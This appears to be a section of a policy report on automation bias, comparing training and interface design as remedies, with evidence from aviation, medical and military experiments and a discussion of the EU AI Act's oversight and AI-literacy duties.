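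Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested something close to a warning on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some of the AIs were described as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Participants changed their answers only 1.7 percentage points less often when the AI was described as still in testing, compared with an overall rate of 23%. Many programs carry a similar notice that they may make mistakes, which this evidence suggests has little effect.

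Skitka compared stronger measures in a second experiment, which she and her colleagues published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). It used the same flight task with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone while the rest worked in pairs. Before they started, the students heard one of three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
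| You must check the aid every time | 3.31 |
| You must check every time, because people rely too much on such aids and make two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Explaining the bias reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. The explanation took only a few minutes, but it helped more than a 90-minute seminar on diagnostic biases helped the medical students. This may be because the task, like the one in the racing case, needed no expertise. But Skitka's students still followed 43% of the automated system's wrong instructions, even though checking them was about as easy as it could be.

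It is less certain that the explanation worked better than the order to check. Skitka reports a significant difference between them and concludes that the order alone had no effect, but her figures don't clearly support this. Scores varied so much within each group that the gap between 3.31 and 2.59 is only about one and a half standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The order may have helped a little, and the explanation a little more.

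None of the instructions given to users reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. When the aid gives a wrong instruction, it appears on the screen and can remind a trained user to look at the gauge. When the aid misses something, nothing appears, so the user has to keep checking without a reminder, which takes attention that knowing about omission errors doesn't provide.

Two other measures had no effect on either kind of error. For half of the students, the aid added the word "Verify" to every instruction, right or wrong. The word therefore didn't help them decide which ones to doubt, and they probably stopped noticing it. Adding a second crew member didn't help either, although he also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. An air force that requires two people to approve each strike should make sure that both have time to review it.

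### Practising with a system that fails

People may take a mistake more seriously when they have been misled by it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All of the students first had a four-hour session on finding and managing faults without the aid, so they knew how to check its advice.

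In a second session, the researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly during practice. For the others, it missed two of ten faults, and the researchers told them afterwards how many they had detected themselves. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

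| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

With only about ten people in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to be due to chance. It is also the clearest evidence that training can reduce omission errors, which Skitka's explanation had not reduced. While the aid was reporting no problem, students who had practised with missed faults looked up information 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for those who had not.

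By the second missed fault, the students who had only had a warning were doing almost as well as those who had practised, because one real failure had taught them the same lesson. The training therefore let users make their first serious mistake in the classroom instead of on the job. That matters a great deal if the mistake would kill someone. It also matters more where users don't find out about their mistakes, because they can't learn from them at work. The students could see the cabin's air supply deteriorate, but a benefits official who wrongly suspends a payment may never hear what happened to the claimant.

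The practice had no effect on commission errors, as students who had learned not to trust the alarm still trusted the diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Participants then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn about the kind of failure they have experienced.

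Training therefore has to include examples of failure in each task the system performs. If an air force trains its planners only on targets that the software has wrongly marked as hostile, they may learn to question those marks but still overlook a hospital that the software has failed to mark.

Practice might also fail to prevent some commission errors, even if it included wrong diagnoses. About 80% of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not looked at all the information needed to check it. The other 20%, about three people, had looked at all of it and still followed the aid, which Jovchevski and colleagues would call "strong" automation bias. Telling these people to check the diagnosis would not help, because they had already checked it.

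In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is right if "prevented" means eliminated, because no group in these experiments came close to that. But training did reduce some errors. Skitka's explanation prevented about a third of commission errors, and practice with missed faults, in an experiment Manzey worked on, prevented most of the first omission errors, though neither helped with the other kind.

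### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

The older experiments used students and simple automated aids. Current language models present a harder problem because they give reasons for their advice, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

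The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Other doctors, who didn't know which group each answer came from, marked the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

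Doctors who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. For the single most likely diagnosis, it was 18.3 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that had them. Twenty hours of training, far more than most employers would give, still left these doctors open to serious mistakes.

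The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. If untrained doctors had lost 30 points overall, the course would have prevented more than half of the damage, but if they had also lost 14, it would have prevented none. The researchers' stated aim in their protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), was to measure the extent of automation bias, and the trial does that better than it tests training.

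Even as a measure of bias, the 14 points may overstate the effect, because the comparison is with doctors who received good advice. A doctor might score 75% without help and 85% with correct recommendations. If he recognised and ignored faulty recommendations, he would still score ten points less than a colleague given correct ones, without showing any bias. A third group working without AI would have made it possible to separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

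The same problem affects the related trials. All 60 doctors in the trial described in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had also had AI training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, and suggests that the benefits may be greater when doctors have AI training too. This is plausible, but it relies on comparing trials that may also have differed in their doctors, cases and software.

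If AI training helps doctors get more from a language model, it could also make them more vulnerable when the model is wrong. The course in Pakistan taught doctors to write prompts as well as to doubt the answers, and doctors who have spent hours learning to use a tool may well use it more. Whether that is good for patients depends on how often the tool is right and whether doctors have learned to recognise when it is wrong.

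Professional experience offers some protection, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms they rated correctly was:

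| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists rejected many of the wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell by 37 points. Years of reading mammograms had given them knowledge to check the suggestions against, which a short course on AI would not. Employers can't use this as a training method, because no course will quickly give an inexperienced radiologist that knowledge.

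### Does knowing about AI make people more careful?

AI literacy courses are based on the assumption that people who understand the technology will rely on it more sensibly. Horowitz and Kahn also collected data on this in their aircraft experiment by scoring participants on an index of their background in AI. Familiarity, such as having heard about AI from friends or in the news, made up two-fifths of the index. Experience of using or programming computers made up another two-fifths, and two quiz questions made up the rest.

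People with scores in the middle of the range changed their answer to match the AI's advice most often, 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the lowest scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. They think people with a little knowledge trust AI too much, while those with more knowledge also see its limits.

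A one-day introduction to AI might therefore move an officer who knew nothing about it from the cautious end of the curve to the middle, where people deferred most. However, Horowitz and Kahn measured people's existing knowledge and did not teach them anything. People who know a lot about AI differ from others in education, work and interest in technology, and statistical controls can only partly allow for this. Someone who learns the same facts on a compulsory course may not behave in the same way.

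The high end of the curve, including the 16% figure, is also uncertain because very few participants scored that high. The average score on the 0-to-1 index was 0.23, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. Only 25 of the 9,016 got full marks on both quiz questions.

Changing an answer can be correct. The researchers gave people some right recommendations and some wrong ones, but the main results count every change the same way. The most knowledgeable people may have rejected more bad advice, or they may have rejected good and bad advice equally because they were confident in themselves. Horowitz and Kahn expected these people to rely on AI by about the right amount, but a lower rate of switching doesn't show that they did.

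*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports a similar difficulty with 185 medical students early in their course. Using AI made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. The researchers took this as a sign that students couldn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful, and recommended coursework on AI and its limitations. But students can accurately report that the AI influenced them without knowing whether it made their answers worse. Asking which changes they regretted would have been more useful. The study didn't test the coursework.

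### Distrust and forgetting

Training that made users suspicious of everything would prevent commission errors but also lead them to reject the system's good advice. The aid in Skitka's first experiment raised the number of correct responses by five in every hundred, so training that made people ignore it would have left them worse off. Skitka did not report whether students who had heard about automation bias also ignored more of the correct instructions. Without that figure, we can't tell whether they got better at spotting wrong instructions or just became less willing to follow any.

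In Bahner and colleagues' study, students became more watchful about the alarm after it had missed faults, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than before. The effect of this kind of training is narrow, which limits its usefulness but also the damage it can do to trust in the parts of a system that work. The extra watchfulness still takes time. An operator with a 112% workload can't look things up a third more often, and he would see a course that told him to do so as unrealistic.

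Attitudes in Skitka's first experiment fit the idea that some distrust is useful. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them. (Skitka states the reverse in her summary, but her correlations are clear.) However, these students may have checked more often for some other reason and so discovered more of the aid's mistakes. In that case, lowering other people's opinion of the aid would not have made them check.

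Researchers know almost nothing about how long the gains last. Skitka tested her students just after instructing them, and Bahner's students practised and took the test on the same day. Bahner's trained students showed no clear decline in their extra checking over the first nine faults, but that covers about an hour of work. Players of the debiasing games in the previous section were tested again after eight or twelve weeks, so researchers could do the same for automation bias.

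There is good reason to expect the gains to fade, because the systems in these experiments failed far more often than most employers would tolerate. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent in 12 of 100 events, Dratsch's AI was wrong in 12 of 40, and Qazi's altered recommendations were wrong in half the cases. Suppose the benefits official sees 30 recommendations a day and one in 600 is wrong. He would see an error about once every four weeks, and each day of good advice in between would give him another reason to stop checking.

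A memorable failure might affect users more than many days of good advice. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures affected them more strongly than successes. Managers who plant occasional errors to check whether officials are paying attention could therefore tell them afterwards whether they caught each one. This training would be ongoing, and it would need changes to the software as well as a trainer.

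In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi's team tested a behavioural nudge on 72 doctors who had already had AI training. The team evidently did not think the training was enough by itself.

### Did anyone measure responsibility or harm?

Cummings was concerned that users who defer to a computer also stop feeling responsible. The reports of the experiments that compared kinds of training don't show whether the training changed how responsible users felt. A student who learned to check the gauges may have felt more responsible for the flight, or may only have learned a procedure.

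Skitka's first experiment has the most relevant data, though everyone in it had the same instructions. Afterwards, students rated how far they agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more tended to have made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The second figure is high for a questionnaire, and it fits Cummings's argument that automation bias and lost responsibility go together.

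However, the students answered the question about responsibility after the flights, so someone who had pressed whatever button the aid suggested might have described this as off-loading responsibility, whatever he had felt at the time. The question was also about responsibility for a task, and a misread gauge would have harmed nobody. A person can feel that a machine is responsible for watching the gauges and still feel fully answerable for the passengers.

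There is even less evidence on harm to others. Horowitz and Kahn's participants identified aircraft as hostile but did not fire at anyone. The patients in Qazi's trial were hypothetical, and the radiologists' ratings in Dratsch's experiment did not affect anyone's treatment. Doctors might be more careful with real patients, or less careful under the pressure of a full clinic.

Researchers who want to fill this gap can't simply ask trained users whether they checked the advice and took responsibility for the decision. When Mosier and colleagues tested whether accountability made airline pilots more careful, pilots sometimes "remembered" seeing evidence that was never there, because they expected it to be. An officer could sincerely but mistakenly report that he had looked at the contrary evidence before approving a strike. Bahner's team avoided this problem by recording every mouse click to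 see what each student had looked at. A similar log would show whether an officer had opened the file on who lives in a building, but not whether he cared about what was in it.

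## Can training substitute for design?

Safety engineers would have expected training to leave many errors. They prefer removing a hazard to teaching people to avoid it, and many use a five-level ranking of remedies from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods explain in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (2017) that the ranking assumes people make mistakes, so a remedy should depend on their behaviour as little as possible. The table uses invented examples to apply the ranking to software that recommends suspending benefits.

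| Level, from most to least preferred | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | The office stops using the software for suspensions |
| Substitution | Replaces the hazard with something safer | The office buys software that makes fewer mistakes |
| Engineering controls | Keep people and the hazard apart | The system can't suspend payments while a payslip awaits review |
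| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Officials take a course on automation bias |
| Protective equipment | Shields the people at risk | Claimants get emergency money while they appeal |

Interface changes rarely reach the top two levels. A better screen may help an official catch more of the software's wrong recommendations, but the software still makes them.

Hospitals have adopted simpler versions of the ranking. AHRQ's *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*, from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, lists "forcing functions" among the stronger actions and software changes among the intermediate ones. CMPA's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, from a Canadian doctors' association, puts training among the weaker actions, along with warnings and double checks. Its example is teaching staff to use "hard-to-use medical equipment". A hospital could also solve that problem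 by buying equipment that is easier to use.

By this standard, hospitals mostly choose weak remedies. Liberati and colleagues classified 42 safety measures that clinical teams at four British hospitals had planned. One was a substitution, six were engineering controls and 35 were administrative, including three training programmes. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of hospital investigations, found that less than 7% of recommendations could be classed as strong or system-focused. One Canadian hospital group, described in *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations*, set out to raise its share of system-focused recommendations from 16% to 30%.

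The researchers graded each measure by its type, not by whether it prevented harm, so these figures aren't evidence that the weak measures failed, and a hospital could meet such a target without making anyone safer. The categories can also mislead. One of the six engineering controls was software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist clicked to confirm having checked it, which the pharmacist could do without reading it.

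Friction has the same problem, because a user can answer a question on a screen without thinking about it. Friction measures are also called "cognitive forcing functions", but they don't force users to think in the way that an engineering control, such as a machine that won't start with its guard open, forces a worker to close the guard.

### How good is the evidence for the ranking?

The ranking has better support in factories and on building sites. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 attempts to prevent injuries. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly when nobody at the workplace had to decide whether to use them. Training was less effective, and Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that it doesn't work alone but may still be essential alongside other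 measures. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the evidence on training was limited.

This finding applies directly to a system that can't act without authorisation, but less well to a display of contrary evidence, which helps only if the user reads it. The workers in the review also had a strong reason to be careful because they risked injury themselves, whereas a careless official harms someone else.

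Liberati and colleagues object that the ranking puts all training in one category, although training ranges from a lecture to a team simulation, and that it ignores whether a remedy fits the hazard. If staff don't know how to carry out a procedure, teaching them may work better than changing the equipment. Their argument is not based on measured effects on patients, but the experiments on automation bias support it. A general warning and practice with a failing system both count as training, yet students who had the practice overlooked far fewer faults than those who had only the warning.

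### Experiments that varied both

Few researchers have compared interface changes and training in the same experiment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on people who use AI advice, notes that studies often don't relate users' skills and expertise to how they rely on the advice. The TADMUS researchers tested their display and training only in combination. Skitka's second flight experiment varied both, and found that training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors, while adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect.

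A much larger experiment on email fraud had the opposite result. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The emails tried to trick people into dangerous actions such as entering a password. The company randomly assigned employees to see no warning above these emails, a short one, or a longer one that gave reasons for suspicion. It also randomly chose half of the employees to receive training. If they fell for an email, a web page explained what they had missed and offered advice, a video and quizzes. Every employee counts once in each half of this table:

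| | Dangerous actions | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 2,994 | 7.6% |
| Short warning | 998 | 2.5% |
| Detailed warning | 893 | 2.3% |
| No training | 2,155 | 3.7% |
| Training | 2,730 | 4.6% |

The short warning prevented two-thirds of the dangerous actions, and the reasons in the longer warning added no reliable benefit. Employees in the training group performed 27% more dangerous actions than those without training. Lain and colleagues suggest that the training page may have given people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study of this kind of training, also found that it could cause misunderstandings and overconfidence.

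The training was weak, though, because employees saw the page only after making a mistake and didn't have to read it. Lain and colleagues limit their conclusion to voluntary training delivered in this way. The warnings had an unrealistic advantage, because the company knew which emails were fake and could put a warning on exactly those. A real filter misses some fraudulent emails and flags some legitimate ones, which would lead people to take its warnings less seriously.

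That advantage probably explains why the phishing warning worked and "Verify", which appeared on every instruction, did not. Both prompts would count as warnings in the hospital ranking, at the same level as training. Their different results suggest that designers should consider how much information a prompt gives the user about the case at hand before they consider what type of remedy it is.

Training may also reduce how much help an interface needs to give. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. After a tutorial, people were right about 60% of the time without help and, in a second experiment, more than 70% of the time with on-screen help. The best results were no better than in earlier research without tutorials, but trained people did about as well when the screen only highlighted telling words, which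 left more of the judgement to them.

These were separate experiments, so the gap between 60% and 70% is only a rough measure of what the screen added. Someone who accepted every prediction of the simpler program would have been right 86% of the time, so the task rewarded deferring. The experiments therefore show only how training and design can help people learn from a machine, not resist one. Neither the phishing study nor the review study involved moral judgement.

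### Two missile systems and two aircraft makers

Accidents allow another, less controlled comparison. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis. Both systems can track, identify and fire at aircraft without further human input, or leave these steps to the crew. The army told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default and trained them with rote drills. The navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify an aircraft and warned them that the equipment could be wrong.

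Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations using much the same technology can either produce or reduce automation bias. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot system required human approval to engage, and a person approved an attack on a misidentified target. Without training that exercises judgement, an approval step like this may change very little.

But the comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because the two services also differed in their missions, staffing and rules. The official review of the Patriot incidents blamed the displays and software as well. As evidence of the navy's training, Kahn and colleagues quote a manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. The manual may reflect lessons from that disaster, so it can't show what the crew had learned beforehand.

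*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame for such accidents on how the military buys and develops software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had written a correction but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it. Telling crews to restart it regularly might have worked as a stopgap, so training could have substituted for design. But both remedies depended on knowing how crews used the system, which the specialists had misjudged.

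Kahn and colleagues use aircraft to examine design. Airbus's software normally stops pilots from exceeding safe limits, while Boeing's warns them but lets them override it. Both approaches have failed. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the aircraft and all 228 people on board died. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could move the controls and had not explained it properly to pilots.

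The Boeing crashes show the risk of relying on users to make up for flaws in a design. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in a particular way, but US investigators found that the pilots responded differently. The company had in effect relied on the pilots' competence for safety without giving them the knowledge they needed.

Still, Kahn and colleagues don't compare accident rates, and they note that both manufacturers have good safety records. Their cases show that highly trained people can fail with a confusing interface and that either design philosophy can go wrong, but not which philosophy is safer or how much training could have compensated for the faults of either.

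ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, argues more firmly that opacity and unreliability are design problems, not operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. This is persuasive for opacity, since no course would have let the artillery targeter see reasons that his screen did not show. But it is too strong as a general rule, because an army can change a system's default mode or retrain its crews without buying a new system.

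### An example with numbers

The choice between training and redesign depends on how many errors each prevents in practice. Consider a hypothetical office with assumed rates, where untrained officials catch 30% of the system's wrong recommendations. Training raises this to 50% at first, but the rate later falls to 35%. If half the staff were trained recently and half long ago, the office catches 42.5% overall. A redesigned screen raises the rate to 50% for everyone, or to only 35% if they click through it.

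| Remedy | Errors caught each week | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 14 |
| Training | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Redesign that works | 10 | 10 |
| Redesign that people click through | 7 | 13 |

The redesign is better than training only if officials using it catch more than 42.5% of the errors. A manager can't assume they will, because friction reduced the effect of bad advice in the experiment with meals but failed in the assessments of psychiatric patients that *AI Watchdog* cites.

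The redesign would also add 20 seconds to each case, which comes to 2.2 hours of work a week, or about 116 hours a year. In an office of ten people, that is more than 11 hours each. Refresher courses would match the redesign if they could keep everyone at 50%, and they would take less staff time if each person needed fewer than 11 hours a year. The experiments on automation bias didn't test refresher courses, but Skitka's explanation took only a few minutes, so the courses are a serious alternative to redesigning the screen.

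Both remedies can lead officials to reject sound advice. If friction lowered accuracy on sound advice by five percentage points, as it seemed to in the meal experiment, officials would make 19 new mistakes a week on the 380 sound recommendations while catching four more errors. Training that made officials distrustful could have a similar effect. An office should therefore count wrongly rejected recommendations before deciding that either remedy has worked.

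It could also use both the redesign and training. If each still prevented the same share of errors as it did alone, officials would miss about eight a week. The redesign might also slow the decline after training. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people retained knowledge only when they actively considered recommendations instead of simply accepting them.

### What only training can do

Designers can build in protection only against problems that somebody has foreseen. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that no one can program an automated system for every event, and that most accidents involve combinations of circumstances that nobody anticipated. When the software reaches its limits, a person usually has to take over, and that person needs to understand the task as well as the interface.

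Users also need recent practice. Two of the three pilots on Air France Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots monitor the systems more than they fly. When the plane stalled, one of them kept pulling the nose up, although a pilot has to point it down to recover. Elish cites research showing that people lose skills when automation takes over. A better display can't replace those lost skills, and the problem grows as automation improves, because users get fewer chances to practise at work.

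Training has limits here too. When the nose of Flight 447 rose far enough, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing. Practice might have prepared the crew for a stall, but to use it they had to disbelieve the cockpit's signals.

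Some emergencies can't be handled by even a well-trained user, so designers don't solve the problem by handing control to the user. Igor Cherepinsky, who directed work on autonomy at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense (2017) that when designers don't know how to do something, they hand control back to a human who may have "zero chance of success".

Training can also teach people to question the arrangement itself, by recognising when their approval is only a formality and knowing whom to tell. A button on the screen could let them report this, but people who allow users only ten seconds for a decision are unlikely to add a button that draws attention to that limit.

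### Who takes the blame?

Even if training worked as well as design, relying on it might be unfair. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in Elish's cases the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

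Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they believed there was too much water in it. No instrument showed them the water level directly, so they had to infer it from a tank that remained full. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with a clogged filter. Journalists nevertheless blamed "human error" in early headlines, meaning errors by the operators rather than the designers or managers.

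Cummings feared that a moral buffer would lead users to shift responsibility onto the machine in their own minds. Elish describes almost the reverse, in which the public and institutions shift responsibility from the machine onto the user. Both can happen in the same case. For example, a doctor may tell himself that the computer turned off the life support, and the hospital may still dismiss him.

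Training could make the unfairness worse. Suppose a benefits office keeps the old screen but gives every official an hour's course on automation bias. If an official then wrongly suspends a claimant's payments, the office can produce his attendance record and say he knew better. The course has made him easier to blame, though it may have done little to improve his judgement. An employer who fears lawsuits might prefer training to a redesign for that reason alone.

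Elish doesn't claim that this always happens, and she chose her cases to illustrate the idea. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Kahn and colleagues say that the software often gets the blame for accidents with autonomous vehicles. We therefore don't know how common moral crumple zones are, and news coverage doesn't reliably show what courts decide.

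The main reply to the fairness objection is that professionals owe competence to the people they affect. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and passengers would be worse off if he could excuse himself whenever the autopilot behaved oddly. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society can't do the same with machines. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards so that users understand a system's limits. An officer who approves strikes without learning what his software can't recognise has failed in his duty, even if the interface is badly designed.

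This reply is right about what users should learn, but it doesn't justify blaming them for what no competent person could have done. The experiments suggest when blame is reasonable. Practice with an aid that missed faults made Bahner's students much more likely to notice faults it missed. An employer can reasonably expect users to notice such faults once it has given them that practice. Until then, the employer is mostly responsible when they don't. But most of the students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, with or without the practice. When most qualified people make the same mistake with the same screen, the employer should change the screen or the training before it disciplines anyone.

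## What do laws and military rules ask of designers and trainers?

Developers and employers cannot always choose between a better screen and a training course, because some rules require one or both. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties for the companies that supply AI systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers"). Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets state benefits, and products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would cover the software that flagged the woman's benefit claim but not the software that suggested targets to the artillery targeter.

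### What providers must build

The main rule on design is in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. They must enable these people to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and that the Act's drafting history doesn't explain why.

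Awareness is a modest aim, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A provider might try to comply by warning users on every screen that people tend to trust software too much. Such a warning would resemble the word "Verify", which had no effect in Skitka's second experiment.

These requirements would cover some faults in the original benefits screen but not others. An official can't correctly interpret "Risk score: 87" without knowing what share of claims with that score broke the rules, so the provider would have to explain the number. He can reject the recommendation, although this takes more work than accepting it. A lawyer could argue that the extra work makes his oversight less effective, but Article 14 has no specific rule against it, and no rule about cheerful assistants.

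Article 14 also lets providers build an oversight measure into the system, where this is technically feasible, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. If a provider finds that officials often miss the payslip because it is in another file, it could move the payslip next to the score or use the instructions to tell officials to open the other file. Safety engineers would prefer the first remedy, but Article 14 doesn't rank the two. The provider still has to design a system that people can oversee effectively, so instructions shouldn't excuse a screen that makes this impossible.

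Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the causes of automation bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility. In the benefits office example, the provider has to make officials aware of the bias, but the office decides whether each official handles 60 or 120 claims a day. If officials accept recommendations because they have no time to check them, the provider can do little about it.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer can't act on an identification until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have confirmed it separately. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, but that person also had other work to do. Two separate checks could work better if the second person doesn't know what the first decided. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement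 if they consider it disproportionate for police, border and asylum work, where a false match could have especially serious consequences.

### What employers must teach

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. Training alone is not enough, because an official who has learned to doubt the software also needs permission to overrule it and, presumably, time to do so, although Article 26 sets no minimum time. Deployers also remain free to organise their own resources. A manager who gives officials ten seconds per claim could say that they have both training and authority, and the dispute would then be about whether they have enough support.

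Article 4, on AI literacy, applies more widely, covering providers and deployers of all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. The original wording, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

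The amendment weakens the duty without abolishing it. The original wording required only best efforts, but an employer whose staff had learned nothing from a course could hardly have called the result sufficient. Under the new wording, it could argue that holding a suitable course was enough. The legislators said strict obligations did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller businesses. But they relaxed the rule for large companies too, when the burden on small businesses would justify an exemption for those businesses. They also gave the Commission and national governments a duty to help, partly by publishing practical examples.

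*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that employers do not need a standard course or a certificate. Its suggestions are sensible but not binding. It recommends starting with the basics of AI and ending with training for particular roles, along with refresher courses and regular checks on whether the training has met its aims. An employer that stopped after the basics might do more harm than good, if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little knowledge of AI defer to it most.

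The regulator also advises employers to keep training records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm. But records of who attended and for how long don't show what anyone learned, and an employer could use them to shift blame onto an official, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, written for the original article, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions "might be ineffective and insufficient". That warning still applies under the new wording, although the change makes it harder to insist on more than reading the instructions.

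### Training now, design later

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They did not postpone Article 4.

Until December 2027, therefore, the Act requires a benefits office to support its staff's AI literacy, but does not require the provider to give them a system they can oversee effectively. Safety engineers would roughly reverse this order, putting design before training. The order seems to result from the delays rather than from a judgement that training works better.

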